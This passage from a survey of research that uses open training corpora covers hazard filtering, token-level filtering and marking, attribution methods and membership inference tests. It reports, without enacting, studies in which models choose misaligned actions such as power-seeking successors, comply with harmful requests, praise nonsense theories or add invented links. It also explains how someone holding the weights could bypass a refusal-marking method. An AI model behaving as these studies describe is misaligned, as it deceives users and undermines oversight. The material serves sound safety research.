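O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding documents containing false biology to the mid-training mix, expecting the model to learn wrong answers. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and on some tests the model's score went up. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

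### Filtering single tokens

A filter that deletes whole documents must either keep a hazardous paragraph or delete the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the relevant tokens. They cite GPT-2, which learned some basic French from short quotations in English documents, as evidence that models can learn from small fragments.

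Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to preserve biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, after a classifier had labelled each token as medical or not. They tried two ways of filtering:

- **Masking** leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them.
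- **Removal** also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model can't use it as context.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

These ratios exaggerate the practical difference because they are based on how well the model predicts medical tokens, which is what the filter stops it from learning. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored close to chance. However, token filtering had a larger effect on one of the exams and on the medical questions in MMLU, with no greater loss in other subjects.

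Filtered models also took longer to retrain. To bring the largest models back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text, Rathi and Radford needed 13 times as many tokens after removal as after RMU, a leading unlearning method. After document filtering, they needed only 1.5 times as many as after RMU.

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject it knows little about. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions nearly as often as medical ones.

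Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. That would be enough to block a whole subject, but not to allow questions about neurology while blocking those about infectious disease. The filtered models were indeed worse at telling those two fields apart.

### Could a model assemble the knowledge from harmless text?

A filter can only remove text that a person or classifier recognizes as relevant. A model might learn chemistry, microbiology and laboratory practice from harmless sources and combine them into a dangerous procedure that no document in the corpus describes.

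The filtered models showed little sign of this. O'Brien and colleagues kept more than 90 percent of the corpus, including some biology, but their models still scored at chance on the completion test. Rathi and Radford's models trained on biology but did no better than chance on medical exams.

However, both studies mainly tested recall. Reasoning from general principles can't reveal which mutation appeared in a particular experiment, so a model that never trained on the result will get the question wrong. The models were also far too weak to plan a procedure with many steps. These results are good evidence that filtering removes specific facts, but almost no evidence about whether a much more capable model could do without those facts.

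Filtering may work less well on such a model. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier detects text about medicine, which isn't the same as text that improves a model's medical ability. It could miss influential text that doesn't look medical. They also warn that the trend towards stronger effects in larger models might reverse if very capable models can learn a subject from the few examples a filter misses. The results with abstracts in the prompt add to the concern because they show that a filtered model can still use hazardous information it is given.

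Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help, because a model that has to work out a procedure will write down much more of its reasoning than one that recalls it. This gives a monitoring system more chances to catch the model.

### Marking hazardous text instead of deleting it

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, argue that a model refuses more precisely if it knows the answers it is supposed to withhold. Their method, Token Inoculation, starts with an existing chat model and has two steps:

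1. They continue pretraining on biology papers, with a special token in front of each sentence that scores as hazardous. About 40 percent of the collection gets this mark.
2. They fine-tune the model on hazardous questions in two versions. With the special token just before the answer, the model learns to give the answer. Without it, the model learns to refuse.

The developer never inserts the token when the model is in use, so the model refuses. The table shows percent accuracy for Qwen2.5 14B. Refusals count as wrong answers, so scores on the hazardous questions can fall below chance.

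| Version | WMDP-Bio | Selected MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9 | 74.2 |
| Refusal training only | 1.9 | 47.9 |
| RMU | 22.9 | 72.7 |

Refusal training alone blocked more hazardous questions than Token Inoculation did, but it also made the model refuse 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 under Token Inoculation. When the models wrote their own answers to hazardous questions, 45 percent of the original model's responses contained usable details, compared with 6.9 percent with Token Inoculation and 3.5 percent with refusal training alone. A developer who cares most about preventing such responses might still prefer refusal training alone.

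Lee and colleagues state that Token Inoculation depends on keeping the weights private. Users gained nothing by typing the special token into a question, and the model refused slightly more often when they did. But someone with the weights could place the token directly before the answer, where the model had been trained to respond to it. The method is therefore unsuitable for the open-weight models that O'Brien and colleagues wanted to protect. Lee and colleagues also didn't compare it with a model trained from scratch on filtered text, so their results don't show that marking is better than filtering.

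### Text about AI systems

Filtering seems to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from *Safety Pretraining*, one trained on a corpus without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the unfiltered one to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and examples of compliance in the prompt worked better on it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a precise fact comes from a few documents, while a general tendency such as rudeness or obedience doesn't require any particular document.

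*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied self-fulfilling misalignment, a tendency that might come from text about AI. Web corpora contain many stories and papers about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, and a model told that it is an AI assistant might behave like those systems.

One study compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM and 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The first was trained on the ordinary text. For the second, a blocklist removed about 9 percent of the pretraining documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems in difficult situations, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens. The AI behaves well in one model's synthetic documents and misbehaves in the other's.

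Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 test questions from articles, interviews and textbooks on AI safety. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, such as building a successor loyal to its developers or one loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. The table shows how often, in percent, each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

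| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31 | 22 |
| More misbehaving AI | 51 | 40 |
| More well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

Adding documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents didn't cover. The effect of adding documents about misbehaving AI was small and didn't carry over.

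A model that chose at random would score 50 percent, so the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AI is better described as having no preference than as preferring to misbehave. The ordinary model was also close to having no preference. The results are much stronger evidence that good examples teach a model to pick the good option than that bad examples make it malicious.

The models may also have learned something narrower than good behaviour. They trained on thousands of documents about each test situation in the article questions. The textbook questions are a better test, but a single model wrote both sets in the same two-option format, so a trained model could do well on both by learning what an approved answer sounds like.

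Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training on example conversations and preference pairs. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action on 34 percent of the article questions, and the model with extra documents about well-behaved AI chose it on 9 percent. The model with extra documents about misbehaving AI also chose it less often than the ordinary model, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the self-fulfilling theory. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

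Timing mattered too. When documents about well-behaved AI were added only in the last 1 percent of training before post-training, the final model chose the misaligned action 15.2 percent of the time. Adding them throughout, which took about ten times as many documents, gave 13.2 percent. Documents about misbehaving AI left the model worse after post-training when they were added late, but not when they were spread throughout training. Hubble's models likewise memorized more from copies placed late in training.

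The extra documents about well-behaved AI reduced the average score on seven capability tests from 49 percent to between 45 and 47. When Tice and colleagues added them throughout training, the model lost 11 points on a test of school science and 11 on a test of everyday physical reasoning. They trained only one model of each kind, so they can't tell how much of the decline is due to chance.

The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more generally. Choosing between two written options is very different from acting with tools over many steps, which these models couldn't do. The post-training was much lighter than what large developers use and mostly covered misuse rather than deception or power-seeking, so more thorough training might reduce the difference between the models.

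### What a public corpus adds

O'Brien and colleagues note that several leading developers say they filter harmful text from their training data but that none gives precise details of what it removed, how much it removed, or how it checked the result. If one of these developers' models scores badly on hazardous questions, outsiders can't tell whether the filter worked or the model learned to refuse.

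With a public corpus, outsiders can inspect a filter's mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues published their training mixes, models and filtering code, though they withheld the filtered dataset as a precaution. Someone could apply the code to the public mix, read a sample of what it removes, and see how much ordinary medicine goes with it. (The same openness could help an attacker decide which text to collect.)

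Other researchers can also try a different filter on the same text. Tice and colleagues used the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model as their baseline and changed the text about AI rather than biology. O'Brien co-wrote both papers, but any group could have done the same with the published files. Tice and colleagues also released their filtered corpora and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic documents, so a critic could check whether the documents resemble the test questions too closely.

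Repeating a full run takes a lot of computing. Each Deep Ignorance model took about 15,600 processor hours, or five days on 128 processors. O'Brien and colleagues released copies of the models saved just before mid-training, and a group that starts from one of these needs to train on only 50 billion tokens instead of 550 billion. This would be enough to test a new mix of documents about AI, since adding such documents late in training had nearly the full effect. Testing a new biology filter would still need the full run, because the released model would already have trained on whatever the old filter left in.

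## Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour

Searching the training data for matching text can show where a copied passage came from, but it is a poor way to find the source of a habit or skill. A model that flatters its users, for example, may have learned to do so from examples that share no phrases with its answers.

Even a behaviour that is easy to spot in training data can come from something other than the examples that show it. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from a set of post-training examples and trained a version of Olmo 3 on the result. The model used bold text in as many of its answers as one trained on the original examples.

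Attribution means estimating which training examples caused a behaviour, whatever words they contain. The standard measure, described in *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024), is to retrain the model without one example and see what changes. Olmo 3's pretraining mix has about 1.26 billion distinct documents, so measuring them all this way would take about as many training runs.

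### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the result of such an experiment without running it. Anthropic describes it as asking what would happen if the training data contained an extra copy of one example. In the usual formula, the example gets a small extra weight, ε:

change in loss on the output ≈ −ε · ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

L is the loss. Its gradient, ∇L, has one number for each of the model's weights, showing how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Its inverse converts the example's gradient into an estimate of how far the extra training would shift each weight.

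Suppose a model has only two weights and we ignore H. If the gradient is (2, −1) for the example and (3, 1) for the output, their dot product is (2 × 3) + (−1 × 1) = 5. With ε = 0.01, the loss on the output falls by 0.05, so the example makes that output more likely. If the dot product were negative, the example would make the output less likely.

For a model with 8 billion weights, each gradient has 8 billion numbers and the Hessian has 6.4 × 10¹⁹. Calculating a gradient for every document takes about as much computing as training on the whole corpus once, and storing them all is out of the question. Researchers therefore use several approximations:

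- They compress each gradient into a much shorter list, using random combinations of its numbers.
- They replace the Hessian with a rough estimate based on how large the gradients usually are.
- They compare only the directions of the gradients. Long documents tend to have large gradients, and would otherwise fill the top of the ranking even when they are irrelevant.
- They score a sample of the corpus, or only the documents that a keyword search finds.

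The formula also assumes that training continued until the loss could fall no further, which isn't true of large language models. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) warns that scores for single examples are noisy and sometimes poorly predict the effect of retraining.

### Passages that state a fact and passages that influence the answer

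*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal et al., 2024) applied a method of this kind, TrackStar, to every passage that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on. The corpus, C4, has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. TrackStar compresses each gradient to 65,536 numbers, but the index still takes up 87 TB. At the same rate, an index of the roughly 6 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take up more than 3,000 TB.

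The team used 5,415 facts, such as which country Carleton College is in. For each fact, they retrieved ten passages with TrackStar and ten with BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model. They checked whether any passage in either set stated the fact. Then they trained the finished model for one more step on each passage and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They ran the comparison on a set of Wikipedia sentences and again on C4.

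| Text searched | Passages chosen by | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | keyword search | 77.3% | 0.41 points |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 points |
| 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences | labels (sentences known to state the fact) | all | 0.52 points |
| All of C4 | keyword search | 84.5% | 0.83 points |
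| All of C4 | TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 points |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar retrieved had more than twice the effect on the model. They also had more effect than sentences known to state the fact.

Many of the influential passages seem to support a good guess. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died (Addis Ababa), the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu, and the model may have linked Ethiopian names with Ethiopia's capital. For the home country of the Munich Symphony Orchestra, the top passage was about a recording by an Amsterdam orchestra. Other passages were noise, such as a podcast listing that ranked as influential for the city where Cadillac was founded.

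The gap between stating a fact and influencing the answer narrowed as models got larger and trained for longer, and it may be smaller than the table suggests. A passage that taught the model a fact early in training will have little effect on a finished model that already knows it. The effect of one training step is also close to what gradient methods calculate, so the test favours them over keyword search. Chang and colleagues did not retrain the model without the passages because it was too expensive, but Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment showed that documents mentioning both halves of a fact matter.

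The method also helps explain wrong answers. Of 1,592 answers the team had marked wrong, 28.5 percent had a supporting passage among TrackStar's top ten, often because the answer was also correct. For example, the model had called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was "comedian".

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation that attribution requires. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider gradient methods impractical for large-scale use and instead train a model to produce embeddings for attribution. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) trace a behaviour to training data using a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept. They report that simple versions of this method match standard influence functions while running over 20 times faster.

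### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), a team led from Georgia Tech, used TrackStar to look for the source of social reasoning in training data. They sorted Olmo 3's web pages and scientific PDFs into 576 categories, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats. They took up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million in all, and averaged the influence scores within each category because they considered the scores of single documents too unreliable.

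They did this for four tests: SocialIQA, which covers everyday social situations; ARC-Challenge, which covers school science; and the social science and STEM questions from MMLU. SocialIQA's scores across the 576 categories correlated at most 0.22 with those of any other test, while the other three tests' scores correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86. Literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer pages supported SocialIQA, and technical documentation supported the other three.

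These are averages per document, so they don't show how much each category contributed in total. The largest category is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a rare kind of document could score highly but have almost no effect on the model. The team also left out code, mathematics, arXiv papers and Wikipedia, about 13 percent of the documents, because the labelling system was designed for web pages. These are some of the most likely sources of scientific ability, so the profiles of the science tests are less complete than SocialIQA's.

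Matlin and colleagues checked the estimates by unlearning rather than retraining. For each topic, they compared the 200 most influential documents with random ones from the same topic. According to HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a data page from the same group, the random sets had 1,000 documents, which puts the influential sets at a disadvantage.

On SocialIQA, unlearning the influential documents reduced accuracy by a median of 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning the random ones. The project page for the later version of the paper, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives differences of about 0.2 points for both sets of MMLU questions, with intervals that include zero. On ARC-Challenge, unlearning the random documents reduced accuracy slightly more.

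Unlearning is weaker evidence than deletion, because forcing a model to forget dialogue could make it worse at questions about people even if it had learned to answer them from other text. The SocialIQA result is therefore reasonable evidence that the influential documents are related to the skill, but not that the model learned the skill from them. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, from August 2026, nevertheless presents the unlearning test as showing what happens when researchers delete the data.

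The project used about 37,000 GPU hours, including the labelling and unlearning. That is more than twice what it took to train one of the Deep Ignorance models from scratch, although the two figures may not be directly comparable. For a question about a single broad category of text, retraining a model without that text could use less compute and give more convincing evidence.

### Unwanted behaviour in preference data

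Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, has traced behaviour to preference data, the pairs of better and worse answers used in post-training. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Goodfire started from a fault in OLMo 2 7B. Before preference training, the model refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor, but afterwards it often complied if the request also included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

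The method compares the model's internal activity instead of its gradients:

1. Take harmful requests that the model refused before preference training and complied with afterwards. Subtract the activity for the refusal from the activity for the harmful answer, and average the results.
2. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, subtract the activity for the rejected answer from the activity for the preferred one.
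3. Rank the pairs by how closely the second result points in the same direction as the first.

Some of the top pairs had prompts requesting crude stories about celebrities and cartoon characters, where the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Few people searching for the source of false messages about competitors would have checked such pairs.

Goodfire then repeated the preference training with changed data. Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs reduced harmful answers by 63 percent, and swapping their labels reduced them by 78 percent. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and removing the output of the worst four reduced harmful answers by 84 percent. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language model judge had less effect, though both did better when the team removed only a few pairs. These retraining results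 directly confirm the estimates for one behaviour and one stage of training.

In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a second Goodfire study, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, what a model would learn from preference data. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They predicted that training would strengthen concepts that were more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci, Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs.

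Their predictions for concepts across the dataset explained 90 percent of the variation in how much each concept changed, compared with 58 percent for behaviours tied to a particular kind of prompt. Both figures are for prompts taken from Dolci, so accuracy could be lower on users' actual requests.

Dolci turned out to contain pairs that reward compliance with harmful requests framed as fiction. Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that Goodfire could trace the problem to these pairs because the dataset includes both answers to every prompt. The study also found that the data teaches models to praise nonsensical physics theories, to add invented links to answers on sensitive subjects, and to write stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. (Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* points out that nobody would think to write a test for the last one.)

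Bhalla and colleagues repeated the preference training with several fixes, on Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping, which changes the reward for an answer according to how strongly it expresses a chosen concept, restored refusals most reliably and kept much of the improvement in general ability. But it can strengthen a behaviour beyond anything in the data, so its success shows that the developer can control refusals and is weak evidence about where the problem came from.

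The fixes for narrower behaviours worked only partly, and only the improvement in invented links was statistically significant. Filtering the fish stories out of the preference data didn't fully stop the model from writing them. The team had left the example answers from the previous stage of post-training unchanged, and found a much larger group of similar stories there.

### Training data linked to stated confidence

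Xia and colleagues looked for the source of a model's stated confidence. They asked OLMo and Llama models questions, then asked for the probability that each answer was correct. For each response, they used a keyword search to retrieve ten training examples about the question's subject and ten that resembled the request for a probability. They then compared the gradients to estimate which group had more influence.

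Xia and colleagues divided the number of comparisons that the subject examples won by the number that the confidence examples won. The ratio was 1.42 for OLMo 2 7B and 1.16 for the first OLMo 7B, but 0.78 for OLMo 2 13B. They suggest that the 13B model may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

The difference is modest, since a ratio of 0.78 means that the subject examples still won 44 percent of the comparisons. The ratios also barely changed when the team left the stated probability out of the calculation, falling from 0.78 to 0.75 for the 13B model. The team takes this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could equally mean that the scores mostly reflect the wording of the question and the prompt rather than confidence.

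For pretraining data, the study searched one version of Dolma for all the OLMo models, although OLMo 2 trained on a different mix. Some of the passages it identified as influential may therefore never have been in OLMo 2's training data. The study also did not retrain the models, so the link between these examples and the models' confidence is only a hypothesis.

### When removing the flagged examples doesn't help

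Rosser and Lee tested attribution on a wider range of behaviours than Goodfire had. They trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 of its post-training examples, starting from the end of mid-training. They ranked the examples with several methods, removed the top 10 or 25 percent, and trained again. For most behaviours, including presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid, removing the top-ranked examples worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal of harmful requests was the clear exception, and is also the behaviour for which Goodfire's results are strongest.

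The methods did work when the source of the behaviour was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause wider misbehaviour, with 6,000 harmless ones. They then used each method to choose half of the mix to remove.

| Examples chosen by | Risky examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50.3% | 13.9% |
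| Gradient-based influence | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Internal activity | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Trained probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

Rosser and Lee think the other habits were hard to remove because Olmo 3 had already learned them in mid-training, as parts of a general assistant character. Training on coding problems alone brought out most of them. Post-training may only have activated that character, in which case no small group of post-training examples was responsible. Their training runs were small and altered only a limited set of added weights, so full post-training might give different results.

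### From post-training data to a pretraining corpus

Even the successful results from post-training are weak evidence that attribution would work on a pretraining corpus, because pretraining corpora are much larger. A method that wrongly flags one example in a thousand would produce 378 false positives among OLMo 2's preference pairs, which a person could check in a few days. The same error rate would produce 1.26 million false positives among the documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix.

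Preference data is also unusually easy to interpret. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which is better, so subtracting one answer from the other removes most of what they have in common. This isn't possible with a web page, because it has no rejected version.

Timing also makes it harder to estimate the influence of pretraining examples. The model sees post-training examples when its weights are close to their final values, so gradients from the finished model give a reasonable estimate of each example's effect. When it saw a page early in pretraining, its weights were very different, and it then trained on trillions more tokens. Removing the few highest-ranked pages may also change nothing if many others had the same effect.

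The obvious way to check these estimates is to remove the top-ranked documents from a pretraining corpus, retrain from scratch, and compare the result with that of removing random documents. None of the studies of Olmo's pretraining data described here did this. A university group could afford to try it on the smallest Olmicro model, but a model that small may not show the behaviours that safety researchers most want to trace.

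## Testing membership inference against known training data

Anyone can check whether a document is in an open corpus by searching for it. With a closed-data model, outsiders have to guess from the model's behaviour, using a test called membership inference. According to *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024), people use these tests to look for copyrighted works and benchmark questions in secret training data, and to check whether a developer has removed a text's influence. Researchers need models with known training data to find out whether the guesses are right.

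### The loss test

Training lowers a model's loss on the text it trains on. The simplest test calculates the average loss per token,

loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

where T is the number of tokens in the text x. If the loss is below some threshold, the test guesses that the text is a member, meaning that it was in the training data.

The weakness of this test is that a low loss can also mean that the text is easy. A weather report full of stock phrases has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, compared the plain loss test with four versions that try to correct for this:

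- **Reference model:** subtract another model's loss on the same text.
- **Compression:** divide the loss by the text's size after a standard program, zlib, has compressed it. Predictable text compresses well.
- **Min-K%:** average only the tokens that the model found least likely.
- **Neighbours:** compare the text with slightly altered copies of it.

Researchers usually report an AUC, which is the probability that a test ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.0. For a claim that one particular document was in the training data, a more useful figure is the share of members that a test catches when its threshold flags only 1 percent of non-members.

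### Members and non-members that differ in other ways

Early results looked good partly because of how researchers chose the texts. WikiMIA, a popular test set, uses Wikipedia event pages from before 2017 as members and event pages from 2023 onwards as non-members. The newer pages mention people and events absent from the model's training data, so they would be harder to predict than the older pages even if the older pages had also been left out of training.

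Das and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words in WikiMIA, without using any language model. At a false-positive rate of 5 percent, it identified 94.7 percent of the members, compared with 43.2 percent for the best published membership test and 52.3 percent for a search for dates in the text. Classifiers that used no language model beat the published tests on all eight datasets the team tried.

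Choosing texts from adjacent months reduces the differences between them but doesn't eliminate them. Scientific papers posted in March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those posted in February to contain either "GPT-4", the name of a model released that month, or a file name used for submissions to a conference with a March deadline.

Membership inference tests do much worse when the training text (members) and the held-out text (non-members) are alike. Duan and colleagues used the Pile's own training and test portions, and none of the five tests reached an AUC of 0.6 on Pythia models except on code from GitHub. They suggest that this is because the models trained on most text only about once, and because members and non-members overlap. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia text also occur in the training data.

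*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) used Pythia's published training order to compare text a model had already trained on with text it hadn't reached yet, at a checkpoint late in the first pass through the data. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two groups should differ only by chance. None of six tests did significantly better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

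A test that uses much more compute does find a signal. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained over 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to compare each text's loss under models that had and had not trained on it. With 128 reference models per test, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained once on a typical amount of data. For a small model, training twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

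In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on data from every stage of OLMo 2's training. They matched members and non-members on vocabulary, and on quality and date where they could, and used infini-gram to remove non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best of 18 tests had an average AUC of 0.68. Among the tests that didn't use labelled examples, the compression test from 2021 did best. Average scores rose with model size up to 13 billion parameters but barely improved at 32 billion.

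Problems from purpose-built mathematics datasets were far easier to detect than other text. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on the rest. This is encouraging for finding contaminated mathematics benchmarks, but it may not extend to novels or news. Shi and colleagues also didn't match the groups on how hard the text was for the model to predict, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the remaining signal.

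On web pages about mathematics, replacing the matched members with randomly chosen ones raised the loss test's AUC by 0.29 and lowered the compression test's by 0.31. A badly chosen comparison group can therefore hide a real signal or create a false one.

Reading the model's internal activity instead of its loss has not yet solved the problem. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tried this on Pythia and on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and detected contamination in none of them. Braun argues that the only exact way to get comparable groups is to split the texts at random before training.

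### How many copies a sentence needs

All of these studies treat membership as yes or no, although a sentence may appear in a corpus once or ten thousand times. Nik Khah used exact counts of sentences from novels to find how many times a sentence must appear before the loss test starts to work. Most of the non-members were sentences from the same books with one word changed, and none occurred in the corpus. The table shows the results for OLMo 2 1B.

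| Copies in OLMo 2's pretraining data | AUC of the loss test |
|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 0.66 |
| 10 to 99 | 0.59 |
| 100 to 999 | 0.57 |
| Famous lines, median about 1,200 | 0.83 |

Sentences with more copies in the training data were no easier to detect, up to about 1,000 copies. The signal became strong only for famous lines, from sources such as *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address. There were only twelve of these, so 1,000 is a rough estimate.

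The higher score for famous lines is hard to interpret because the model may have memorized them, or they may be easy to predict because many other texts quote parts of them, imitate them and discuss them. Comparing two corpora doesn't distinguish these explanations, because lines that are famous in one are famous in the other. The gap in loss between the famous lines and their altered versions grew with model size, while the lines' fame stayed the same, which is some evidence for memorization.

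The choice of non-members had a large effect here too. When Nik Khah compared the famous lines with ordinary modern sentences instead of altered versions, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94. Altered versions are also flawed, because the author's word usually fits better than the substitute. The original had the lower loss in at least 92 percent of pairs, and for the 1B and 7B models the gap was about the same whether the original occurred a few times or hundreds of times in the training data. A test that compared each sentence with its altered version would therefore appear highly accurate without detecting any memorization.

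To avoid comparing different sentences, Nik Khah ran the same 747 sentences through both OLMo 2 and Pythia and calculated two differences for each one:

- OLMo 2's loss minus Pythia's loss
- the logarithm of the count in OLMo 2's corpus minus the logarithm of the count in the Pile

If having more copies of a sentence in the training data improves a model's performance on it, OLMo 2 should do relatively better on sentences that are relatively more common in its corpus. One model family might do better on Melville's prose in general, so the analysis compared sentences only with others from the same book. The rank correlation was −0.084 for models with about 7 billion parameters and −0.065 for those with about 13 billion, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. In both cases, the number of copies accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The result for the larger models could be due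 to chance, and the study ran them at reduced numerical precision, which adds noise.

### A training run with documents chosen by coin flip

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, controlled which documents a model trained on. They repeated the mid-training of OLMo 2 1B, a stage of 50 billion tokens that follows 4 trillion tokens of pretraining:

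1. They assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. The documents in a pair had similar lengths and were about equally hard for the model to predict.
2. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the training data.
3. They followed Ai2's recipe with the same data in the same order, replacing about 0.2 percent of the chunks of text with the chosen documents.
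4. They scored every document with the new model and with Ai2's released model, which served as a twin that had trained on the same data apart from those chunks.

The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the chosen document went in once and a search had found no long overlap between either document and OLMo 2's data. For each document d, the team calculated

gain(d) = log-probability per token under the new model − log-probability per token under the twin

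and subtracted the gain of the document left out from the gain of its partner. The average difference was 0.0221, which means that one exposure made each token about 2 percent more probable. The inserted document had the larger gain in 85.4 percent of pairs.

Subtracting the held-out partner's gain is essential. Scientific papers that neither model had trained on still gained 0.042 on average, because the new model had trained on many similar papers. Being in the training data added only another 0.023. Without the subtraction, most of the apparent evidence of membership would have come from training on other papers.

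The twin is an ideal reference model that no outsider would have. The table shows how the simplest test performed with more realistic reference models. Its last column gives the number of pairs needed to detect, with 80 percent probability, that a model was trained on a collection.

| Reference model | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss test) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not given |
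| Checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Ai2's run with the data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Twin | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

A reference model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good as the twin. But training one requires the developer's data, which outsiders don't have when the model is closed. The figures for both reference models are therefore close to a best case.

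### What a positive result means for one document

An AUC of 0.767 sounds useful, but it is a poor basis for accusing a developer of using a particular document. Suppose someone tests 1,000 documents, of which 10 percent are members. At 3.8 percent detection, the test catches about 4 of the 100 members. At 1 percent false positives, it also flags 9 of the 900 non-members. Only about 30 percent of the accusations would be correct:

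3.8 / (3.8 + 9) ≈ 0.30

If half of the documents were in the training data, 79 percent of those flagged as members would be flagged correctly. If only 0.2 percent were, more than 99 percent of the flagged documents would be false positives. An outsider usually doesn't know what share of the documents were in the training data.

The test's detection rate varies a lot by type of document. Scientific papers that were never inserted also had large gains, so a single threshold high enough to exclude them is too strict for short posts. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each group of documents, the test detected 52 percent of the Stack Exchange posts, 5.5 percent of the full-length papers, and 16.5 percent of members overall.

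Adjusting each score for how much it varied from token to token raised the overall rate to 31.4 percent. In the example above, that rate would make about 78 percent of the accusations correct. Achieving it would also require the twin and comparable non-members for each type of document, and the team set some of the thresholds using only a few non-members.

### Why a collection is easier

Evidence that is too weak for one document can be strong for many, because random variation averages out. In the coin-flip experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. For an average over n pairs, the ratio of signal to noise is 0.71 × √n. A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs a ratio of about 2.49 to succeed 80 percent of the time, so

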